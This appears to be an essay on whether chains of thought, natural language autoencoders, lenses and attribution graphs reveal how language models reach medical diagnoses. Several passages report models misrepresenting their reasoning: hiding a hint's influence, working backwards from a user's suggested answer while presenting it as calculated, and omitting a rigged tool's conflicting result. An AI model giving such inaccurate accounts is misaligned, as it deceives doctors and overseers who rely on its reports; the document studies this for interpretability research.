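Researchers can alter the written reasoning instead of the question by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, or replacing all of it with three dots. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need that reasoning to reach it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applied the three-dot test to chains of thought that had failed a hint test, using general knowledge questions and small open models. The hint test had classed at least 80% of the hinted answers as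 unfaithful because the reasoning did not mention the hint. Yet replacing the reasoning changed more than 20% of these answers in many settings, and 60% in one.

### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because it is a short summary of a complicated computation. To test this, they sampled many chains for each question. When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the two small Llama models. Extra samples made little difference for any of the three models when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or took the form of black squares beside an option.

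These figures depend on a language model that classified whether each chain mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it flagged only 31% of the real ones. Checking more chains makes at least one false mention more likely, so some of the increase may come from the model's errors. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dot test on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusion, which strengthens that result.

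They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model writes for it. Let x_h be the question with the hint, and c_h the reasoning the model writes after seeing the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose a referral note for the pregnant woman says "I think this is gallstones". Without the note, the model gives gallstones a probability of 0.20 (all numbers here are invented). Adding the note but keeping the reasoning written without it raises this to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.15. Removing the note but keeping the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it gives 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.30. More of the note's influence would then reach the answer through the reasoning than directly, even if the reasoning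 never mentions the note.

Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for the professor's hint in all three small models on all three sets of questions. This is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the answer, but not that it accurately describes where the answer came from. In the example, the reasoning raises the probability of gallstones by making a one-sided case for them, and a reader would not learn that the note had prompted it. Whether we call this unfaithful or incomplete, a doctor could mistake the model's answer for independent confirmation of the referring colleague's guess.

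### Comparing the text with the computation

Lindsey and colleagues compared written steps with attribution graphs on arithmetic problems. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the value that it wrote down. Another problem needed the cosine of a large number, which the model could not calculate. When the user suggested a final answer, the graph showed the model working backwards from that answer to a cosine that would fit. The model presented both values as calculated, so a reader could not have distinguished them from the text alone. A model could invent a medical explanation in the same way, by settling on a disease and then selecting the findings that supported it.

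*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes how to look for this difference with probes. The researchers collect reasoning that a model wrote while solving a problem, and reasoning that it wrote after they gave it the answer and asked for a convincing derivation. They delete the instruction from the second set, run both sets through the model, and train a classifier on the activations at the end of each text. This classifier might learn to recognise a confident tone rather than backwards reasoning, so it should also have to outperform a classifier given only the words. Nobody outside the companies could run this comparison on the three models that Afolabi and colleagues tested, because it requires access to the models' activations.

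### Translating activations into English

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a way to turn an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is a written description instead of a list of features. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. Each round of training has four steps:

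1. Record an activation h at one layer of the original model, for the Claude models usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Give h to the first copy, the verbaliser, in place of one token in a fixed prompt. The verbaliser writes a description, z.
3. Give z to the second copy, the reconstructor, which never sees h. It outputs its own estimate of the activation, ĥ.
4. Calculate the error, ‖h − ĥ‖². Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

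The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their descriptions therefore left out 20% to 40% of the variance.

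At first, the verbaliser cannot read activations and writes nonsense, so the researchers begin by training it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and they acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The verbaliser's descriptions may therefore partly reflect Claude's assumptions about how a language model thinks.

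#### How a fluent description can be wrong

Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true statements, so a description can include false statements if they help the reconstructor approximate the original activation. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than specific details, and that false statements did not become rarer with training. This is a problem for medicine because a description might correctly report a complication of pregnancy but name the wrong one, and a differential diagnosis depends on identifying the specific condition.

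Like a probe that adds up a patient's findings, the verbaliser may reach a diagnosis that the original model did not. It is a copy of a language model and has the same medical knowledge, so it can make much more complex inferences than a probe. From an activation that represented only the findings, it could infer preeclampsia and include it in the explanation. The reconstructor could then infer the findings from "preeclampsia" and reconstruct the activation with little error. Training would reward the pair for naming a diagnosis that the activation did not contain.

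Statements that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting true statements harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to settle individual cases. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely affects the reconstruction, so the two copies do not seem to use a private code. However, the researchers could check only statements about the text the model had read. It is harder to establish whether a description is right about a diagnosis that appears nowhere in the prompt.

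The strongest check on a description of a model's activations is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description included a rabbit as the planned rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model more likely to give an odd number, and random steering of the same kind worked less well.

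Fraile Navarro and colleagues have used translated activations in their triage study, but the case studies in the paper that introduced the method concern poems, languages, calculations and rewards. A medical version of those case studies would change "preeclampsia" to "gallstones" in a description of the model's activations and check whether the model stopped asking about vision. Anthropic already has an autoencoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the preeclampsia case.

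### Concepts that the model uses but does not state

A diagnosis can be an intermediate step that a model never writes down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarised in July, introduces a method for finding such steps. The Jacobian lens refines the logit lens, which is unreliable at early layers. Before applying the model's output step, the Jacobian lens multiplies the activation by a matrix, J, which converts it into the form that the final layer uses:

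word scores at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

The researchers calculate J(ℓ) by measuring how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer at the same and later positions, then averaging over 1,000 prompts. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation tends to make the model produce, either next or later in the text.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This test is more demanding than suppression because the researchers predict a specific new answer.

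They also split average activations for an unstated concept into the part that the lens can express in words and the rest. The expressible part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it produced the predicted answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers held the expressible part fixed. A probe for a diagnosis could therefore score well by reading mostly from a component that hardly affects the answer.

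Whether a concept affects the answer also depends on the question. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" during every task. Replacing it with "French" changed the author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. It could likewise represent preeclampsia but answer a familiar question without using the diagnosis. Researchers could test for this by replacing preeclampsia with another disease and checking whether the same replacement changes the model's answers about symptoms, tests and treatment.

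Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens has trouble with disease names longer than one token, although the researchers describe extensions for them.

The same experiments also bear on whether a model can report its own internal states. When the researchers added a concept such as "lightning" to Sonnet 4.5's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought, it named the concept in most trials. Fuellen and colleagues state that a language model has no direct access to its computations, so its explanations are not genuine introspective reports. Their view is a sensible default, but given this result it may be too absolute. However, naming one strong, artificial concept is much easier than explaining how several findings led to a diagnosis.

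### What agreement would add

Suppose the model reads the referral note about gallstones and asks the pregnant woman whether fatty meals make her pain worse. In its chain of thought, it writes that the pain and the liver tests point to the gallbladder. This alone shows only that the model can give a plausible reason for its question. A translated activation that mentions gallstones suggests that the model represented the diagnosis, but the verbaliser could have produced the word even if the activation did not encode it. If replacing the gallstones direction in the activations with the preeclampsia direction makes the model ask about vision instead, then the change in direction affects the question, but we still can't tell whether the findings or the note led the model to gallstones.

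If all three agreed, together they would support the claim that the model represented gallstones, used that diagnosis to choose its question, and reported this step accurately. None of them supports that claim alone. Researchers would have to remove the note and the findings separately to test whether the model also reported its reasons accurately. If the gallstones representation disappeared when they removed the note but not when they removed the liver tests, the model would have reported its diagnosis accurately but not its reason for it.

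The translation has to come from a token before the model writes "gallstones", because later activations will contain the word. The written reasoning and the translation are not fully independent. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model, so both may name the textbook diagnosis for the same set of symptoms. This problem affects the intervention less, because the intervention depends on what the original model does, so it should count for more when the three disagree.

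Disagreement can also be informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum to solve with a software tool rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's different result. The translated activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed that features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a model that forms a diagnosis from the patient's history, receives a contradictory laboratory result, and reports the diagnosis without mentioning the conflict.

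## What active features do and do not show about reasoning

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model stopped asking about the pregnant woman's vision and asked about decreased appetite instead. At least three processes could have produced this change, and only one involves comparing diagnoses.

### Three explanations for one changed answer

The model may have compared two diagnoses and, once preeclampsia was removed, selected a question to test gallbladder disease, which had become the leading explanation.

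The model may instead have named a typical symptom of the disease whose features were most active, without comparing the two diseases. Suppressing the preeclampsia features left those for gallbladder disease most active, and loss of appetite is a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

The topic may also have shifted. Suppression pushes the model away from preeclampsia and probably from related subjects such as pregnancy and high blood pressure. The rest of the prompt mentions upper abdominal pain, nausea and abnormal liver tests, and "decreased appetite" often appears near such words in medical writing, so the model could produce that phrase without making a diagnosis.

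Of the possible explanations, weighing fits the answer least well. Many abdominal illnesses reduce the appetite, so a doctor checking for gallbladder disease would probably learn more by asking about fever or yellowing of the eyes. This is only a slight reason to prefer the other explanations, because strong suppression may put a model in a state that it would never reach on its own.

Changing one finding in steps would be a better test. Researchers could lower the woman's blood pressure from 162/98 to normal, a few points at a time, which should make preeclampsia gradually less likely. Suppose its probability has fallen to 0.40, with biliary disease at 0.60, and disturbed vision still occurs in 40% of patients with preeclampsia and 2% of those with biliary disease. Asking about vision would then change the probability of preeclampsia to 0.93 if her vision is disturbed, or 0.29 if it isn't.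 If loss of appetite occurs in 40% of patients with preeclampsia and 50% of those with biliary disease (also invented figures), asking about it would change the probability only to 0.35 if she has lost her appetite, or 0.44 if she hasn't.

If a model weighs diagnoses, its question should therefore still be about vision for a while after biliary disease becomes the more likely cause. If it instead retrieves a typical symptom, the question should change as soon as the biliary features are more active than the preeclampsia features. Researchers could run the same test inside the model by gradually suppressing the preeclampsia features.

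Suppressing only the biliary features, which represent the rival diagnosis, may reveal little about whether the model compared the diseases. If the model still asked about vision, it might never have compared them, or it might have compared them and still found vision the best question. Suppressing the features for both diseases together would be more useful. If the model still asked about appetite, the biliary features were probably not the source of that answer.

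Researchers could also change the rival diagnosis by giving the woman normal liver tests and a history of migraine with aura, which often disturbs vision. Preeclampsia may still be the leading diagnosis, but asking about vision no longer separates it well from migraine. Or they could offer the model a choice between asking about disturbed vision and asking about swollen ankles. Swollen ankles are common in preeclampsia, but also in late pregnancy generally, including among women with gallbladder disease.

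| Experiment | Weighing diagnoses | Retrieving a typical symptom | Shift of topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the blood pressure until biliary disease is slightly more likely | Still asks about vision | Asks about a biliary symptom | May hardly react, since the text is still about blood pressure in pregnancy |
| Suppress both diseases | Asks about another possible cause | Names a symptom of the next most active disease | Still asks about appetite |
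| Make migraine the rival | Becomes less likely to ask about vision | Still asks about vision | Still asks about vision |
| Offer vision or swollen ankles | Chooses vision | May choose either | May choose either |

A doctor may also ask about vision for a reason other than diagnosis. In its written rationale, Claude called visual disturbances a red flag for severe preeclampsia. A doctor already sure of the diagnosis could ask about them to judge how much danger the patient was in. Researchers could largely rule out this reason by asking the model which symptom would best distinguish the two most likely causes.

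They would also need many patients, both to get a more precise average and to check whether the model processes some patients differently from others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task. Its method groups examples by how the model processes them, then looks for a circuit in each group. A model might weigh diagnoses for one patient and retrieve a symptom for the next, and an average over both patients would not describe either process.

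### What a preeclampsia feature might represent

All these experiments assume that the researchers correctly identified the features for each disease. Queloz and Beckmann point out that "the" preeclampsia feature is shorthand for several representations with subtly different contents. Lindsey and colleagues grouped all of these together, including the representations of preeclampsia's symptoms.

Grouping features is a reasonable way to make a graph readable, but suppressing the group removes the diagnosis and some of its symptoms together, so the result does not separate their effects. If suppressing only the features for the disease's name left the question unchanged, while suppressing only the symptom features changed it, the diagnosis would look much less important than it does in the published graph.

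Features can also combine things that a doctor would keep apart. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, an autoencoder cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the training data unless further assumptions are made. Texts about preeclampsia nearly always concern pregnancy and high blood pressure, so a feature that seems to stand for the disease might stand partly for that combination.

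The graph doesn't rule this out, since the strongest inputs to the preeclampsia features came from pregnancy and high blood pressure. Researchers could compare the woman with another at the same stage of pregnancy and with the same blood pressure, but with no symptoms and normal laboratory results. Features for the diagnosis should be less active for the second woman, while features for high blood pressure in pregnancy should be about equally active for both.

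### Different features from the same data

Another research team might not find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random initial weights. They paired the features of one autoencoder with those of another to maximize the overall similarity between pairs. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner.

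Two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42% of their features, compared with 30% for the much larger Llama 3 8B. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (0.865 out of 1). Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. Similarly, two teams studying the same medical model could disagree about whether it had a preeclampsia feature without either having made a mistake.

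The overlap depends on how the autoencoders are trained. It was larger with longer training and with an older type of autoencoder that penalises the total strength of the features. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller autoencoders of that type and found more than 90% of the features in both autoencoders. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that two autoencoders gave similar directions for the same disease chapters, so directions built from many features may be more stable than single features. The preeclampsia features came from a transcoder, which Paulo and Belrose did not test, so the 30% figure does not necessarily apply to them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that autoencoder features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

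### Several circuits for one behaviour

Barez and colleagues observe that features describe a model's activations in isolation, while many behaviours arise from interactions between components. Researchers therefore look for circuits, sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour, for example with attribution graphs. But more than one circuit may reproduce the same behaviour.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

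In one study, researchers found 85 circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be validly interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so perfect intervention results did not determine which algorithm the network was using.

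As the network's hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models are far larger and trained on far more tasks, so the first result suggests they would have more interpretations and the second suggests fewer. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at scale should show why.

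In GPT-2, two largely different sets of connections can each do the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They looked for a small set of connections that could do this with all the others switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common, and each was right every time.

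When Chen and colleagues removed either set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, so both sets matter to the model in some way. But a set that works in isolation may contribute differently when the whole model is running, and the second search was designed to find an alternative. Chen and colleagues still consider such circuits meaningful, but they object to calling any one of them *the* mechanism for a task.

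#### One mechanism or several?

Different circuits may also be different descriptions of the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of words. Circuits for common and rare words looked different, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

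Their tests could detect real differences. In small models that they had trained to use two distinct rules, the same procedure found circuits that differed in both function and structure. If the earlier result holds more widely, two attribution graphs for the pregnant woman could look quite different but describe the same process.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reaches a less reassuring conclusion. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 on the task with John and Mary, varying seven choices that an analyst has to make, including how to disable a connection, how to score the result and how large a circuit to keep. All the settings came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit, and Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour arises and how concentrated it is.

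Two combinations chosen at random produced different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers and the next most common to late layers. The circuits also differed in function, so the statements didn't differ only in wording. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27% of the pairs still pointed to different parts of the model.

These studies are compatible because Makou and colleagues kept the method the same and varied the text, while Mahale varied the method. Circuits may be consistent in function when researchers use the same method but contradict each other when the methods differ. Mahale's study is a single-author preprint about one small model and one task, and its circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size. None of this work tested attribution graphs.

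#### When it matters

Méloux and colleagues note that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the available ones let people predict and control a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether a network has one true decomposition and suggests using different descriptions for different purposes. A doctor would have little reason to care which of 85 circuits represents a diagnosis if all of them led to the same prediction about the next patient.

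But the explanations may disagree about whether the model used a diagnosis. Other differences between the acceptable graphs for the pregnant woman don't matter if all of them lead through preeclampsia. If half of them instead lead directly from her symptoms to "visual disturbances", the conclusion depends on which graph a researcher happened to build.

Researchers could test the most important claim about the preeclampsia case by training several transcoders from different random starting points, building a graph with each one, and having different people group the features without seeing one another's work. This would be expensive for a large model, but it would be a much more direct test than another example of a single graph.

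### How much trust a sound path can justify

Queloz and Beckmann think the preeclampsia graph justifies some trust in Claude's answer. They call features and connections "sound circuitry" when these reflect the structure of a subject closely enough to produce reliable answers. The path from the woman's findings to preeclampsia, and from there to its other symptoms, corresponds to real medical relationships, so in their view it can warrant local trust, "for this type of diagnosis in that type of case".

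Their standard does not require the model to weigh rival diagnoses. A model that recognised preeclampsia and retrieved a typical symptom could satisfy it if the connections were medically correct and controlled the answer. They say that Claude activated rival hypotheses much as a clinician would in a differential diagnosis, but the graph shows only that features for a rival were active, not that the model compared it with preeclampsia. They could be right about local trust even if no comparison took place.

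Trusting the model more broadly would require a more general procedure. Queloz and Beckmann give an example from arithmetic, in which Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in one layer to add ordinary numbers and to work out which month comes eight months after June. A medical equivalent would combine evidence in the same way for every disease. The connections in the preeclampsia graph concern only that disease, so they give little reason to trust the model on pneumonia.

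A model with a sound procedure can still give a bad answer if it fails to activate the procedure, applies it incorrectly or has other mechanisms that override it. Queloz and Beckmann describe a model trained on Manhattan taxi journeys that contained an accurate map but sometimes lost track of its position on unfamiliar routes. They also cite research on models that made mistakes when matching brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. A medical model could likewise have a sound procedure for diagnosing preeclampsia that works on textbook prose but fails on a hurried note full of abbreviations.

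These parallel mechanisms also make negative results hard to interpret. If the preeclampsia path is inactive for another patient, the model may have reached the diagnosis by a different but sound route. A crude shortcut doesn't prove that the reasoning is bad either. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. A rough association between high blood pressure in pregnancy and preeclampsia could play a similar part in a sound diagnosis.

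This argument is persuasive, but if neither an inactive circuit nor a shortcut counts against understanding, almost any disappointing result inside the model can be explained away. Researchers would need to say in advance what would count as failure. Behaviour is the most practical criterion, and Queloz and Beckmann recommend testing whether a model handles novel cases, ignores irrelevant changes in framing and responds to relevant ones.

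Their objection to relying on a model's record with similar patients also applies to local trust. A doctor whose patient might have preeclampsia or a rarer condition cannot tell whether a graph from a textbook case applies to that patient.

### Objections from medicine

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that explanations are unlikely to help doctors in the ways people had hoped when they make decisions about individual patients. Ghassemi and colleagues thought that the methods available in 2021 could not reliably earn health workers' trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias in a single patient's case.

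Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, likewise warn against requiring explanations of black-box medical systems. Such a requirement would in practice mean using a second method to rationalise the system's output. The black box would still make the decision, but its users would falsely believe they understood it better, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

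Attribution graphs improve on earlier methods because researchers can use them to predict what altering the model will do, then test the prediction. Suppressing the preeclampsia features, for example, could have left the answer unchanged, which would have shown that the prediction was wrong. Heat maps laid over X-rays and rationales written after the fact usually come with no such test.

The objection about individual patients is harder to answer because building and checking a graph takes an expert hours, and the explanation may still be ambiguous, as it was for the man with swollen ankles. A neat graph with "preeclampsia" in the middle could also give a doctor a false sense of understanding, because the doctor would naturally read the label as a diagnosis and the arrows as reasons. For now, these methods are more useful for studying how a model behaves across many patients than for deciding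 whether to trust its answer about one.

#### Models that are interpretable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that important decisions call for models whose workings people can follow from the start, instead of black boxes with explanations added later. She helped develop a case-based model for classifying masses on mammograms, published in 2021. Such a model might do more good than a more accurate black box if doctors could see when it was wrong.

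Black boxes are usually defended as more accurate, at least for complicated data such as images and free text. Babic and colleagues suggest that this belief may be one reason many of the AI-based medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration use them. There is also some evidence that the clearly named concepts in an interpretable model can contribute little to its answers. In the triage tests, altering the hazard concepts in Steerling-8B, a language model built around named concepts, had about as much effect as altering randomly chosen ones.

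That result is only weak evidence against Rudin's position. Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters, so nobody could follow its whole calculation, whereas a doctor can check every step of a scoring rule with a dozen findings.

The two approaches could also work together. A language model could read the notes and fill in a list of findings, and a simple program could then calculate how those findings change the probability of each disease. Nobody would need to search the activations for evidence that the model weighed the findings, because the program's calculation would be visible. A doctor could check the list against the notes. The approach would still need good figures for how common each finding is in each disease, which may not exist for rare conditions, and it would fail if the language model left out a crucial detail.

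### Comparing models with doctors

Doctors do not always compare possible diagnoses either. Medical educators often draw on dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, automatic recognition from slow, deliberate analysis. An experienced obstetrician may recognise preeclampsia almost immediately and start comparing explanations only when something doesn't fit, such as a normal blood pressure.

For a textbook patient, retrieving a typical symptom of the obvious disease may be close to what an expert does. A fairer test uses patients whose findings conflict, because a good doctor would slow down and reconsider. If a model still answers as though the case were typical, it lacks something the doctor has, even if their answers on textbook cases were similar.

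Doctors' explanations are also imperfect. Queloz and Beckmann cite research in which people felt confident that they understood a familiar mechanism, then discovered how fragmentary their understanding was when they had to explain it. A doctor who recognised a disease at a glance may reconstruct the reasons afterwards. A model's inaccurate account of its own reasoning therefore does not prove that the reasoning was bad.

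The human mind also consists of many processes, but Queloz and Beckmann argue that the abilities that make up understanding tend to go together in people more than in language models. Someone who can explain why preeclampsia affects vision can usually also recognise the disease, notice a mistake in a colleague's account of it and say what would change if the patient weren't pregnant. Medical exams rely on this, since they test only a small sample of what a doctor will have to do.

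A language model can more easily have one of these abilities without the other. When someone asks Claude how it added 36 and 59, it describes the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one, but its attribution graph shows the two parallel paths instead. In another study that Queloz and Beckmann cite, GPT-4o correctly explained an alternating rhyme scheme, then tried to rhyme "out" with "soft" in a poem, and then correctly said that the two words do not rhyme. A model might similarly explain preeclampsia correctly but fail to apply the explanation to a patient.

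It is therefore fair to hold a model to the same standard of reasoning as a doctor but ask for more evidence that it meets that standard. Fast recognition should be acceptable from both. But a good explanation or a high exam score is weaker evidence about a model than about a doctor, because it is less likely to come with the other abilities people would expect.

The amount of further evidence needed depends on what the model is for. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) argues that explanations should be sufficient for doctors and patients, not exhaustive, and that the minimum should depend on the risks of each clinical situation. A model that suggests extra questions for an obstetrician to consider may need only a good track record and an obvious way for her to ignore it. For a model that decides whether a pregnant woman with a headache can stay at home, there should also be evidence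 that its advice changes appropriately as her blood pressure rises.

This extra demand is easier to meet for a model than for a doctor. In an afternoon, researchers can have a language model assess the same woman fifty times, with a slightly different blood pressure each time and no memory of the earlier versions, which no obstetrician could do. Most of the experiments that would distinguish weighing evidence from retrieving an answer need little more than that.
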